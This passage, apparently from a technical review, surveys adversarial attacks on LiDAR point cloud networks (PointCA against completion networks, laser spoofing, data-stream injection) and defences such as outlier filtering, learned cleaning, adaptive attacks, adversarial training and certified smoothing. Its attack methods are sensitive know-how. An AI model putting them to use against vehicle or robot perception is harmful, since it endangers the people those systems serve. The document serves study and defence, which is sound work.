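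The software covers object detection and semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to each measured point. It can attack detectors by using gradients to shift, delete or add points, or by searching for harmful changes using only the model's output. It attacks segmentation models by altering the image-like grid they compute from the scan. Gkillas and colleagues use it on two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND, and three segmentation models, LENet, CENet and FIDNet.

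LiDAR-SHIELD doesn't include a completion or occupancy model either. Adding one looks feasible, since the attack program only needs outputs and gradients, but a developer would have to supply an objective based on the distance between shapes. All the attacks are digital. For example, when the program shifts points to fool a detector, it can move each point up to a fixed distance in any direction, whereas a laser could move it only along its beam.

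### An experiment that would connect the two

PointCA can alter every point but assumes access to the data. Attacks with lasers and mirrors don't need that access, but they add or erase points in bulk, and researchers have tested them on detectors and position estimates. Even for these targets, *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, identifies limited real-world testing as a gap (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026).

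*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) comes closer to combining the two approaches. Its digital attack can only delete points or shift them along their beams, and it does so in one-degree wedges, chosen because they matter most to the detector. Against PointPillars, the attack needed 30 wedges to hide every car in a test at 5 to 8 metres, while random selection needed 50. ATLAS's hardware-based removal rates cover sectors no narrower than 10 degrees, so control over single degrees remains an assumption. Restricting PointCA's points to their beams in the same way would show how much of its effect depends on movements that a laser can't produce.

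A cheap first test of completion would run an occupancy model on ATLAS's altered sequences. EFFOcc is a good candidate because *OccStress* has already tested it on Waymo data. The full experiment would need a real LiDAR and an object whose complete shape is known, such as a parked car that researchers have scanned from every side:

1. Scan the car from one side and complete the clean scan.
2. Repeat this with a laser, mirror or attached object in place, and calculate S-NRE.
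3. Delete or displace the same number of points at random in the clean scan, as a control.
4. Measure how accurately the equipment places points, optimise a perturbation within those limits, and deliver it to the sensor.

Comparing the crude attack with the optimised one would show whether optimisation is worth the effort, since a crude attack might be enough. In the corruption benchmark by Tesema and colleagues, a wall behind the object nearly quadrupled AdaPoinTr's error, and Nagata and colleagues have injected false walls with a laser. But the benchmark's walls stood only 0.01 to 0.05 units behind the object, which is about 5 to 23 centimetres if a 4.5-metre car is scaled to one unit. The laser would have to place a wall that close while leaving the car's own points intact.

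### Access to the data stream

Attackers who break into the vehicle's or robot's software avoid the physical limits. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes attacks within a vehicle's communication channel that add false points or replay old scans. With this kind of access, an attacker could give the completion network exactly the scan that PointCA computed, but they would first have to gain that access by other means, because PointCA does not provide it.

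The time needed to compute an attack could be another obstacle. Lang and colleagues' attack on an autoencoder took about 0.7 seconds per cloud, and a LiDAR unit running at 10 scans per second produces seven scans in that time. Faster hardware or starting each search from the previous scan's perturbation would reduce the delay. The delay matters less for a robot that scans a stationary object before grasping it.

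An attacker with this much control also has simpler options. In an example from the 2024 survey, the attacker feeds the vehicle old LiDAR data while a car ahead slows down. The attacker could also delete an obstacle from the scan or, with deeper access, change the completed shape directly. PointCA would be most useful where a person or another program checks the incoming scan but not the network's output, since the altered scan still resembles the original object.

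If the victim accepts scans from outside, the attacker can submit a malicious file without breaking in or using a laser. For example, a company might run a service that completes uploaded scans, or a robotics team might download object scans to plan grasps in advance. In both cases, the attacker has no time limit for preparing the file and can control every coordinate in it.

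## Defences that clean the input

Deleting or moving the attacker's points before the scan reaches the network weakens an attack. A simple filter deletes points that look out of place, while a learned cleaner tries to move such points back onto the object's surface. The best filter that Hu and colleagues tried against the PointCA attack undid most of the damage on PCN, but only a third or less on RFA, GRNet and VRCNet. Even these results overstate how well the filters work, because the attack did not account for them.

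### Three filters

Simple random sampling (SRS) deletes a fixed share of the points at random. It should work when an attack depends on a few displaced points. For example, if the attack depends on ten points and SRS deletes 30 percent of the scan, all ten remain only about 3 percent of the time. But if the attack spreads its effect over hundreds of points, about 70 percent of them remain, mixed with genuine points in the same proportion as before.

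Outlier filters are more selective. A point that an attacker has pushed off a scanned surface usually lacks the close neighbours that most points on the surface have. A threshold filter calculates each point's average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours and deletes the point if this distance exceeds a fixed value.

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) uses the same average distance but derives the cut-off from the scan. With $\bar d_i$ for the average distance of point $i$ and $m$ points in total, it computes the mean and standard deviation

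$$\mu=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bar d_i\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\bar d_i-\mu)^2}$$

and keeps point $i$ only if

$$\bar d_i<\mu+\alpha s$$

A smaller $\alpha$ makes statistical outlier removal (SOR) delete more points. Engineers already used SOR to clean raw scanner data when Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018) applied it as a defence against adversarial point clouds in *DUP-Net*. They compared it with simple random sampling (SRS) on 300 altered clouds. In most of them, adversarial points made up a larger share of the points SOR deleted than of a random selection.

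### When a sparse region looks like an outlier

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) applies one cut-off to the whole scan. This suits the evenly sampled shapes in classification datasets, but the density of a partial scan is uneven, so SOR can wrongly classify genuine points in sparse regions as outliers.

Suppose a scan has 900 points with an average neighbour distance of 0.02 and 124 points on a sloping side with an average of 0.06. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.013. With $\alpha=1.1$, the value that Zhou and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both used, the cut-off is 0.039, so SOR deletes the entire sloping side. An attacker can displace a point in the dense region until its average neighbour distance has almost doubled, and SOR will still keep it.

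The result does not depend on how sparse the sloping side is. In an idealised scan with exactly two spacings, SOR at $\alpha=1.1$ deletes the whole sparser region whenever it holds less than 45 percent of the points, however small the difference in spacing. A larger difference raises the standard deviation, and therefore the cut-off, in proportion. In real scans the distances vary within each region, so the loss is less complete.

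An attack that scatters many points also raises SOR's cut-off, which may be why SOR flagged slightly fewer points when Hu and colleagues let the attacker move points further. Doubling the movement scale $\eta$ from 2.5 to 5 lowered the number of flagged points, out of 1,024, from 68 to 65 on PCN and from 91 to 88 on RFA.

### What the filters restored on completion networks

Hu and colleagues applied the filters to scans altered by Geometry PointCA. SRS deleted 30 percent of the points, the threshold filter used a cut-off of 0.05, and SOR used two neighbours. The table gives S-NRE at $\eta=5$, where 1 means full recovery, and the same ratio for filtered clean scans.

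| Network | Attacked, SRS | Attacked, threshold | Attacked, SOR | Clean, threshold | Clean, SOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCN | 3.45 | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| RFA | 3.20 | 2.64 | 2.51 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| GRNet | 2.85 | 2.85 | 2.58 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| VRCNet | 3.34 | 2.86 | 2.63 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Random deletion had little effect, which suggests that PointCA doesn't depend on a handful of points. SOR did best on every network. In absolute distances, it removed about four fifths of the error the attack added on PCN, a third on RFA and VRCNet, and an eighth on GRNet. Hu and colleagues varied the settings of all three filters, but large errors remained on most networks.

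It is not clear from the table why PCN recovers so much better. SOR flagged fewer points in the scans altered for PCN than in those for RFA, so the number of deletions can't be the reason. PCN's max pooling may concentrate the attack's effect in a few displaced points, which SOR then removes. On GRNet's grid, the combined effect of many small displacements could remain after SOR removes the most conspicuous points. Hu and colleagues tested neither explanation.

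On PCN, tighter movement limits helped the attack get past the threshold filter. S-NRE after filtering was 1.76 at $\eta=1.5$ and 1.67 at $\eta=5$, although the looser limit did more damage without a filter. A fixed cut-off catches points more easily when they move further, so an attacker who expected this filter would do better with smaller movements.

### Filtering when attacks are rare

SOR raises the error on clean scans by 8 to 20 percent, and a robot would pay that price on every scan. Let $c$ be the error that the filter adds to a clean scan, $g$ the error that it removes from an attacked one, and $q$ the share of scans under attack. Filtering lowers the average error only if

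$$q>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

On PCN, $c$ is about 0.002 and $g$ about 0.025, so SOR improves the average completion only if at least 8 percent of scans are adversarial. This threshold is about 10 percent for VRCNet, just over 20 percent for RFA and about 40 percent for GRNet. Few real systems would face attacks that often, and for the rest SOR makes the average completion worse.

However, one badly wrong shape can do more harm than many slightly blurred ones, so the average isn't the only thing that matters. If one unit is the width of a 20-centimetre object, SOR adds 0.4 millimetres to PCN's normal error and removes about 5 millimetres of error under attack. Many grippers could tolerate the extra 0.4 millimetres. On GRNet, SOR adds 0.3 millimetres and removes only 0.5, which is hard to justify.

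The threshold filter is better suited to permanent use on PCN. It worsens results on clean scans by only 2 percent, and its benefit outweighs that loss once about 1 percent of scans are adversarial. But its cut-off has to suit the density of the scan. If a distant car returns 40 points and engineers scale its length to one unit, the points are about 0.09 apart, and a cut-off of 0.05 deletes nearly all of them.

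Both filters might also do less harm in practice than on clean renderings, where every point they delete is correct. In a real scan, SOR would remove some stray points too, which might improve the completion even without an attack.

### Removing off-surface and critical points

Lang and colleagues tested two defences on their autoencoder. The first removes off-surface points using a threshold filter with two neighbours and a cut-off of 0.04. The second deletes the critical points, at most 128 of the 2,048, and passes the rest to the autoencoder.

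The table gives S-NRE, in squared distances, and the share of reconstructions that a classifier assigned to the source's class.

| Input | S-NRE, no filter | S-NRE, off-surface removed | S-NRE, critical removed | Source class, no filter | Source class, off-surface removed | Source class, critical removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Output attack, forced target class | 24.67 | 3.10 | 3.04 | 11.4% | 79.5% | 80.7% |
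| Latent attack, forced target class | 18.64 | 3.68 | 3.66 | 17.7% | 72.0% | 74.5% |
| Output attack, any wrong class | 8.88 | 1.76 | 1.52 | 31.4% | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| Latent attack, any wrong class | 9.04 | 2.49 | 2.20 | 28.6% | 77.5% | 81.9% |

An S-NRE of 3.04 corresponds to about 1.7 in unsquared distance, which is within the range of error that remained on the completion networks after SOR. Deleting the critical points does almost no harm on a clean cloud, because nearby points take over their role.

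When the target class is forced, the latent attack does less damage than the output attack before filtering but more after it. An attack that is weaker without a defence can therefore be more dangerous against a defended system. Hu and colleagues tested the filters only against Geometry PointCA, so the same could be true of Latent PointCA.

Lang and colleagues tuned the off-surface filter by testing 16 combinations of settings on the output attack itself and keeping the best. The other combinations left an S-NRE of up to 4.28. A defender who doesn't know the attack in advance can't tune the filter this way.

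Critical-point removal could delete a much larger share of the input on PCN, because PCN's latent vector has as many numbers as a PointCA scan has points. Hu and colleagues did not test this defence.

### Why the label recovers and the shape does not

After either defence, traces of the target remain in the reconstruction. In one example, an attack made the autoencoder reconstruct a table as a sofa. With the defence, it output a table again, but the top was shaped like the sofa's seat. Even the mild attack that accepts any wrong class left a car flatter and narrower than it should have been, like its target, a sofa.

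Lang and colleagues attribute this to their attack moving away points that would have prevented the target output. Deleting the points that create that output doesn't restore the moved points. Suppose a corner of the tabletop gave a feature its largest value, 0.9, and the attacker shifted that corner until the largest value fell to 0.5. A filter that deletes floating points elsewhere leaves the feature at 0.5. Points that have slid along the surface also remain, since they still have close neighbours.

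The classifier can still label a shape correctly when its surface is wrong, because the shape only has to fall on the right side of a boundary between classes. A table with a curved top, for example, is still closer to a table than to a sofa. The rise from 11.4 to 80.7 percent therefore shows that the object is mostly recognisable again, but the S-NRE of 3.04 shows that its surface is still in the wrong place. The label may be enough for a system that sorts objects by type, but a robot putting a cup on a table needs to know where the tabletop is.

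Lang and colleagues also tried to detect attacks from the leftover traces by training a second classifier to tell reconstructions of filtered adversarial clouds from reconstructions of filtered clean ones. It was right about 69 percent of the time for the latent attack and 60 percent for the output attack, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If errors are equally common on adversarial and clean clouds, 60 percent accuracy means a false alarm on 40 percent of clean scans, which is far too many for routine use.

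### Learned cleaning and its results on classifiers

A filter can't restore points it has deleted, so in DUP-Net, Zhou and colleagues added an upsampling network after SOR. The network is trained on clean 3D models to place new points evenly over a surface, and doubles the number of points. This is meant to move the cloud back towards the kind of shape the classifier was trained on. In the original tests, the best version of DUP-Net eliminated 83.8 percent of attacks that shift points and 50 percent of attacks that add them, but only 9 percent of attacks that delete 200 points.

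IF-Defense models the whole surface instead of making local repairs. It uses an implicit function, a network that estimates whether a given position in space lies inside the object. The surface is the boundary between inside and outside, and the defence optimises the points of each incoming cloud until they lie on it.

Diffusion purification adds random noise to the altered point cloud, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. There must be enough noise to mask the attacker's small displacements, or they will survive the process, but too much also erases the object's details.

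Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose Adversarial Point Counterattack (APC), a defence that needs less computation. It is a small network that outputs a corrective displacement for each point, and it learns from pairs of clean and adversarial clouds made with three different attacks. The paper compares APC with several older methods, but not with diffusion purification. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a PointNet classifier behind each defence. Accuracies under attack are averages over 11 attacks on ModelNet40 and seven on ScanObjectNN, the dataset of real scans.

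| Defence | ModelNet40, clean | ModelNet40, attacked | ScanObjectNN, clean | ScanObjectNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 6.0 | 80.4 | 9.4 |
| SRS | 86.1 | 55.7 | 78.3 | 61.2 |
| SOR | 86.3 | 65.8 | 79.7 | 69.4 |
| DUP-Net | 85.5 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 71.6 |
| IF-Defense | 84.8 | 80.6 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| APC | 86.6 | 84.7 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

SOR looks much stronger in these classification results than on completion networks, partly because the figures measure only whether labels are correct. Its performance also varies widely by attack, which the average doesn't show. On ModelNet40, it restored accuracy to about 84 percent against simple point shifts but only 16.7 percent against HiT, an attack that hides its changes in geometrically complex areas.

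APC's lead should be treated with similar caution, because HiT is one of the three attacks in its ModelNet40 training data. When Jung and colleagues trained separate versions of APC on one attack each, accuracy averaged 86.2 percent against the attack used in training and 74.8 percent against the others. Training on three attacks narrows that gap, but accuracy against a new attack still depends on how closely it resembles those used in training.

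Some of these defences would be too slow for a moving machine. A LiDAR unit may deliver a new scan every 0.1 seconds, but IF-Defense takes 3.2 seconds per cloud and DUP-Net takes 0.3 seconds. APC takes 0.002 seconds.

The most worrying result for completion is that IF-Defense lowers accuracy on clean ScanObjectNN scans from 80.4 to 43.3 percent. The cleaning does more harm there than any attack that gets past it. Jung and colleagues describe these scans as noisy and missing many points. A surface model designed for whole objects probably fits such scans poorly, and the inputs to a completion network are always incomplete.

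A cleaner can also produce clouds that look fine but don't suit the network that processes them. DUP-Net reduced the accuracy of another classifier, DGCNN, on clean ModelNet40 shapes from 90.1 to 54.2 percent.

### A cleaner that does the completion network's job

A cleaner for classifiers can safely restore the whole object, because the classifier still has to label it. Placed in front of a completion network, the same cleaner would do the completion itself. If it could accurately reconstruct a whole chair from an attacked scan of the front, the completion network would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the network would receive an invented rear surface and process it as measured data.

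Such a cleaner would also be open to the same kind of attack. *AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues, 2019) cleaned the input to DGCNN with an autoencoder of the design that Lang and colleagues attacked. The classifier attack by Xiang and colleagues succeeded every time without a defence, but in 9.2 percent of cases with the autoencoder, compared with 18.8 percent with the SOR filter and 43.2 percent with the SRS filter. However, that attack targeted only the classifier, and Lang and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to this type of autoencoder can make it output a different object.

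Hamdi and colleagues designed an attack to fool the classifier both directly and after an autoencoder has processed the cloud. In one example, the autoencoder reconstructed an altered toilet as a chair. When a newly trained autoencoder cleaned the input, the attack succeeded in 17.2 percent of cases, nearly twice the rate of the older attack. This result measures transfer from one autoencoder to another, and an attacker with direct access to the autoencoder used for cleaning would probably succeed more often.

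A better design for completion would correct the points on the measured side without filling in the missing side. APC suits this because it moves existing points and can't add new ones. Engineers could train it on pairs of clean and attacked partial scans to restore the completion network's latent vector. It would then resemble DWCNet's built-in noise module, except that its training data would include optimised perturbations. It still couldn't repair deliberate deletions, which look like the scan's natural gaps. Jung and colleagues tested APC only on classifiers.

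### Attacks designed to pass the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. It is the fairest test of a filter, because a filter that works only against attackers who are unaware of it offers little security once they learn about it.

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) obstructs gradient-based attacks because it either keeps a point or deletes it. A tiny movement doesn't affect that decision until the point crosses the cut-off, so the attacker has no useful gradient for choosing which way to move the point. Zhou and colleagues counted this as an extra source of robustness.

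Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, got around statistical outlier removal (SOR) with a simple approximation. At each step of the optimisation, they worked out which points SOR would keep, passed only these through the upsampler and the classifier, and calculated gradients as if the selection were fixed. They used these gradients to move the points, then worked out the selection again.

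With DUP-Net, the classifier was 86.3 percent accurate on clean clouds and 84.5 percent accurate on clouds from an attack designed without regard to the defence. An attack designed to account for the upsampler but not SOR lowered accuracy to 74.7 percent, and one designed to account for both lowered it to zero.

The filter did not prevent the attack, but the attacker had to roughly double the total displacement, from 0.77 to 1.62. If all 1,024 points share the larger displacement equally, each moves about 0.05, on objects that span 2 units. Sun and colleagues say the altered clouds were still almost indistinguishable by eye.

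Sun and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent (PGD), which caps how far each coordinate can move. With a cap of 0.01, the attack cut DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4 percent. They call this attack naive but list it with the adaptive ones, so it is unclear how much it used knowledge of SOR. Jung and colleagues, by contrast, report that DUP-Net was 84.5 percent accurate under PGD. An attack's settings evidently matter as much as which attack is used, so a high score against a list of standard attacks is weak evidence of security.

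The other defence that Sun and colleagues broke, GvG-PointNet++, is designed to detect bad input inside the network. The network predicts the object's centre from each local part of the cloud and ignores parts whose prediction is too far off. Sun and colleagues attacked these predictions so that the network also ignored genuine parts, until too little remained to classify the object. When changes were capped at 0.05 per coordinate, accuracy fell to zero, compared with 5.4 percent for an attack on the class label alone. At a tighter cap of 0.01, accuracy was 17.9 percent, so the headline success rate of 100 percent applies only to the looser limits.

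An attacker might use SOR in a similar way. Bunching points together in a dense region lowers the average neighbour distance, which can lower the cut-off. SOR may then delete a genuine sparse region that it would otherwise have kept. In an attack on a completion network, that region could be the only part of the scan that distinguishes a chair from a sofa.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud* similarly describes existing classifier defences as either too narrow or easy to bypass with adaptive attacks.

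The filters tried on completion networks and autoencoders have not been tested against an attack of this kind. Hu and colleagues optimised PointCA against the unprotected network and applied the filters afterwards, and Lang and colleagues did the same with their attacks. For a comparison, Hu and colleagues borrowed the movement limit from an attack that Ma and colleagues (2020) built to beat SOR on classifiers, but they did not include SOR in their own optimisation loop.

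Doing so would take only a small change. If $K$ stands for the operation that keeps the points SOR would keep, the attacker minimises

$$\text{CD}\big(f(K(X^P+\delta)),\,Y\big)$$

and recalculates $K$ at every pass, as Sun and colleagues did. The S-NRE of 1.47 that SOR left on PCN would probably rise. It might not return to its undefended level, because the attacker has to control a whole surface while keeping the points that matter below the cut-off, and changing a label is easier than that. SRS would need one more step, since its selection changes at random, and the attacker would have to average the gradient over many random samples.

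## Defences in training, certification and cross-checking

A filter leaves the network behind it as vulnerable as before, so an adaptive attack that passes the filter can still work. Engineers can instead train the network to tolerate altered scans, prove a limit on how much an altered scan can change its output, or check the completed shape against other measurements. Only training has direct evidence from a completion network under attack. It lowered PCN's error by 3 to 13 percent on the kinds of object PCN was trained on. A limited search in October 2026 found no such proof, or certificate, for a network that outputs point clouds. Checks against other measurements look promising for surfaces the sensor can see, but their detection rates on completed shapes are unknown.

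### Adversarial training with a shape error

Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns and teaches it to give the right output anyway. For a completion network $f$, with partial scan $X^P$ and true shape $X$, the aim is

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\text{CD}\big(f(X^P+\delta),\,X\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner step keeps the network fixed and moves the scan's points to raise the Chamfer error. The outer step keeps the altered scan fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower that error. An altered chair scan therefore becomes a training example whose correct answer is still the original chair.

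If the inner step always found the worst perturbation, a low training error would also rule out targeted attacks on the training scans, because completing a chair as a table would produce a large error. In practice, the inner step only approximates the worst perturbation with a few rounds of projected gradient descent (PGD), so stronger attacks may remain.

Wu, Huang and Fang (2021), in *3D Point Cloud Completion with Geometric-Aware Adversarial Augmentation*, trained PCN on adversarial scans about a year before PointCA appeared. They mainly wanted better completions, and their perturbations only increase the error, without aiming at a target. PointCA was therefore the first attack to steer a completion network towards a chosen shape, although it was not the first work to generate adversarial scans for one.

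### How PMPD restricts the perturbation

Ordinary PGD pushes many points off the surface, and Wu and colleagues worried that the network would learn from this noise instead of from the object's geometry. Their method, projection on the mean of principal directions (PMPD), lets each point move along only one line:

1. Estimate the surface's orientation at the point from its 20 nearest neighbours.
2. Find the two principal directions, the perpendicular directions along the surface in which it curves most and least.
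3. Add the two directions and scale the sum to length 1, which gives $d$.
4. Calculate the gradient $g$ of the Chamfer error and keep only its part along this line, $(g\cdot d)\,d$.
5. Move the point by a multiple of that part and apply the movement limit.

On a horizontal surface whose principal directions are the first two axes, $d$ is (0.71, 0.71, 0). A gradient of (0.6, 0.2, 0.7) becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0), which removes the upward part that would have lifted the point off the surface under PGD.

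The curvature along $d$ is the average of the two principal curvatures. At a saddle that bends equally up and down, this average is zero, so a point can move along $d$ and stay close to the surface. On a cylinder, the direction of least curvature would be better, because the surface is straight along its length. Wu and colleagues also tested that choice, which they called PMCD.

To save time, training used only one attack step per batch, starting from the previous epoch's perturbation, so the attack could grow stronger over several epochs. The attack was reset every 15 epochs of the 30-epoch run.

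Wu and colleagues also gave the network separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial scans, while sharing its other weights. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's features by their mean and spread, which differ between the two kinds of scan. In deployment, nobody knows whether an incoming scan is adversarial, so it is unclear which set of layers to use. Wu and colleagues do not specify which set processed the adversarial test scans.

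### Small gains on PCN

The table gives the Chamfer distance from the true shape, multiplied by 1,000. The attack is PGD with five steps. The familiar categories are the eight used in training, and the unfamiliar ones are guitars, motorbikes, pistols and skateboards.

| Training | Familiar, clean | Familiar, attacked | Unfamiliar, clean | Unfamiliar, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.66 | 24.17 | 14.08 | 28.80 |
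| PGD | 11.44 | 21.10 | 15.58 | 26.06 |
| Any direction along the surface | 11.28 | 22.66 | 15.23 | 28.50 |
| PMCD | 11.10 | 23.55 | 14.56 | 29.11 |
| PMPD | 11.05 | 23.16 | 15.17 | 28.56 |

On clean scans of familiar categories, PMPD lowered the error by 5.2 percent, from 11.66 to 11.05. The comparison is slightly uneven because the adversarially trained networks used half the initial learning rate and were trained on both a clean and an altered version of each scan. The standard network is also weak, with an error about a fifth higher than the 9.64 that Yu and colleagues list for PCN, so even PMPD's error is higher than that of a well-trained PCN.

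PMPD lowered the error under attack by only 4.2 percent, less than it did on clean scans. The ratio of attacked to clean error, a measure comparable to S-NRE, was 2.07 with standard training and 2.10 with PMPD, so PMPD made PCN more accurate but no less sensitive to the attack.

Training with plain PGD worked better as a defence. It cut the error under attack by 13 percent and lowered the ratio to 1.84, although it had an advantage because the test used the same kind of attack as the training. If attackers are free to create the outliers that Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid, a network may need to see them in training.

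Both methods increased the completion error on clean scans of unfamiliar objects, by 8 percent for PMPD and 11 percent for PGD. For guitars, the increases were 31 and 41 percent. A household robot often meets objects outside its training categories, so this loss of accuracy could outweigh the benefit. On clean scans from four other new categories that resemble the training set, such as benches and buses, all methods performed about the same as standard training.

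These results don't show how well the networks would withstand PointCA, which uses many more steps and pushes the completed output towards a particular shape. Hu and colleagues tested PointCA on normally trained networks. The obvious next experiment would be to run it on the PGD-trained PCN.

### Robust training of classifiers

Research on classifiers has moved on from plain adversarial training. *Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) presents MAPR, which penalises a network if its prediction changes a lot when the object's geometry barely changes. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents MRPD, which trains a point cloud model to imitate an image model, a text model and a stronger 3D model. *3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives each class a reference vector and pulls the features of its members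 towards it.

The table shows accuracy in percent. Averages cover eight attacks for MAPR and MRPD and five for 3D-ANC. "AT" stands for adversarial training as each paper implemented it.

| Method and test | Clean, standard | Clean, AT | Clean, new method | Attacked, standard | Attacked, AT | Attacked, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPR, PointNet, ModelNet40 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 37.9 | 44.2 | 53.1 |
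| MAPR, PointNet++, ScanObjectNN | 79.5 | 79.1 | 74.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| MRPD, ModelNet40 | 71.0 | 90.0 | 90.5 | 21.1 | 65.9 | 72.6 |
| MRPD, ScanObjectNN | 52.7 | 83.5 | 78.8 | 10.0 | 64.2 | 67.4 |
| 3D-ANC, PointNet, ModelNet40 | 86.2 | – | 87.1 | 39.5 | 25.3 | 78.8 |

Adversarial training helped in the first two papers but made PointNet worse in the third. The result evidently depends on the attacks used in training and testing. MRPD's undefended model is much less accurate on clean shapes than one would expect, so it is fairer to compare MRPD with adversarial training, which it beats by 3 to 7 points under attack.

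The averages combine results from mild and severe attacks. On real scans from ScanObjectNN, PointNet trained with MAPR was 68 percent accurate after an attack that removed 100 points, but 6 percent accurate under a PGD attack that limited how far each coordinate could move. Across five classifiers, MAPR's average gain over standard training fell from 20 percentage points on ModelNet40 to 9 on ScanObjectNN. When Alonso and colleagues filtered the inputs with SOR before classification, ordinary adversarial training beat MAPR on real scans for three of the five classifiers.

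3D-ANC's 78.8 percent looks far better, but the main tests used nine attacks that predate it. An attack designed around its reference vectors might be more effective.

### Which methods depend on class labels

Huang and colleagues' method is the least suited to completion. It spaces the reference vectors of $K$ classes as evenly as possible, so that any two of these unit vectors have a dot product of $-1/(K-1)$. With four classes, they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Training then draws the features of all chairs towards one vector, which makes chairs hard to confuse with tables but also removes the differences between chairs that a decoder needs to reconstruct a particular one.

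MRPD needs class names for its text model, and it uses the labels to skip training examples that a teacher model gets wrong. DesenAT, the method in *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025), also relies on labels. It deletes the points that contribute most to the correct class's score, then trains the classifier on the remaining points. It targets ordinary corruption rather than attacks.

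DesenAT could still be useful for completion if developers ranked points by how much their removal increases the Chamfer error. The network would then train on the deletions that increase the error most instead of random ones. Tian and colleagues measure a point's contribution by its Shapley value, the average change in the score when the point joins a subset of the others. A scan of 1,024 points has $2^{1024}$ subsets, so any implementation has to estimate the value from a sample of them.

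MAPR's penalty would be the easiest to transfer, because it compares two predictions and needs no label. For completion, it could become

$$\frac{\text{CD}\big(f(X_1),\,f(X_2)\big)}{\|G(X_1)-G(X_2)\|^2+\epsilon}$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two slightly different versions of a scan, $G$ describes their local geometry, such as curvature, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. MAPR creates the second version with a small rotation and random noise. A completion network should rotate its output along with the scan, so training would have to undo the rotation before comparing shapes. The result would resemble Wijaya and colleagues' consistency loss, which compares completions from different viewpoints. MAPR takes 2 to 2.5 times as long to train as a standard classifier, about half the time of PGD training.

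### What a certificate proves for a classifier

A certificate proves that no attack within a stated limit can change the result, even if the attacker knows the defence, whereas tests can only show that particular attacks fail.

The most common approach is randomised smoothing. As *PointCert* (2023) explains, it adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a point cloud, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. The winning label can't change as long as the total perturbation is smaller than the certified radius. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the two most common labels receive shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the votes, and $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution, the standard formula is

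$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(z(p_1)-z(p_2)\big)$$

With $\sigma=0.05$ and shares of 90 and 10 percent, the radius is 0.064, which limits the combined Euclidean length of all the displacements. If 1,024 points share it equally, each may move 0.002, whereas PointCA's tighter setting allowed the dense point in the earlier worked example to move 0.0875. More noise increases the radius but blurs the shape. This form of smoothing covers only moved points, not added or deleted ones.

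*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) covers all three changes by taking a vote over small random subsets of the cloud. If an attacker changes only a few points, most subsets contain none of them. In a simplified version of the argument, an attacker who alters 10 of 1,024 points leaves 85 percent of random 16-point subsets untouched. At worst, the other 15 percent all switch from the correct label to the runner-up, so the correct label still wins if its original lead was more than about 29 percentage points.

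The guarantee disappears when the attack alters many points. With more than 43 altered points, most subsets contain at least one of them, and with 100, only 19 percent of subsets contain none. PointCA starts by adding noise to the whole scan, so a guarantee based on the number of altered points would not apply to it.

### Why shapes need a different certificate

Voting doesn't work for completion networks because it needs many runs to give the same answer, and no two noisy runs produce exactly the same cloud of thousands of coordinates. Averaging the outputs doesn't work either, because if some runs produce a chair and others a sofa, the average is neither.

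*Center Smoothing* (2021) avoids the vote. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns a central output, the one with the smallest median distance to the others. It then calculates a limit $\varepsilon_2$ on how far this output can move if the input changes by no more than $\varepsilon_1$:

$$\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon_1\quad\Rightarrow\quad d\big(\bar f(x+\delta),\,\bar f(x)\big)\leq\varepsilon_2$$

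where $\bar f$ is the smoothed network. In tests on autoencoders and image reconstruction, the limits were tighter than those of an earlier method. Such a guarantee would suit a robot well, for instance a proof that no small attack can move the hidden side of a mug by more than a centimetre. It would limit only the error that the attack adds, not the error of the clean completion.

Chamfer distance is a poor choice for $d$ because the proof combines distances between several outputs. Suppose cloud A is a single point at 0, cloud B has 99 points at 0 and one at 1, and cloud C has one point at 0 and 99 at 1. Under CD-P, the distance is 0.005 from A to B and 0 from B to C, but 0.495 from A to C, so two small distances don't guarantee that the third is small. The earth mover's distance doesn't have this flaw when all clouds have the same number of points, as PCN's outputs do, but it takes more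 computation.

Occupancy prediction is easier to certify because its output is a set of labelled cells, so each cell can be decided by majority vote. But a driving grid like TFusionOcc's has 640,000 cells, and proving all of them at once needs far more evidence than proving one label. Smoothing also multiplies the run time. If one completion takes 10 milliseconds, 1,000 noisy copies take 10 seconds unless they run in parallel.

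### Checking the completed shape against the scan

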